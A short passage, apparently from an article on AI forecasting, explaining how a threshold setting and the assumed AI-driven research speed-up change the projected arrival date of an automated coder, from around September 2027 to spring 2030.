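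The threshold matters less on this measure, since raising it from 20 to 32, the value in the group's full model, delays the date by only about four months. But the starting point is still very uncertain. An automated coder would arrive around September 2027 with the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported, or in the spring of 2030 with a speed-up of 1.04 times, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible value.
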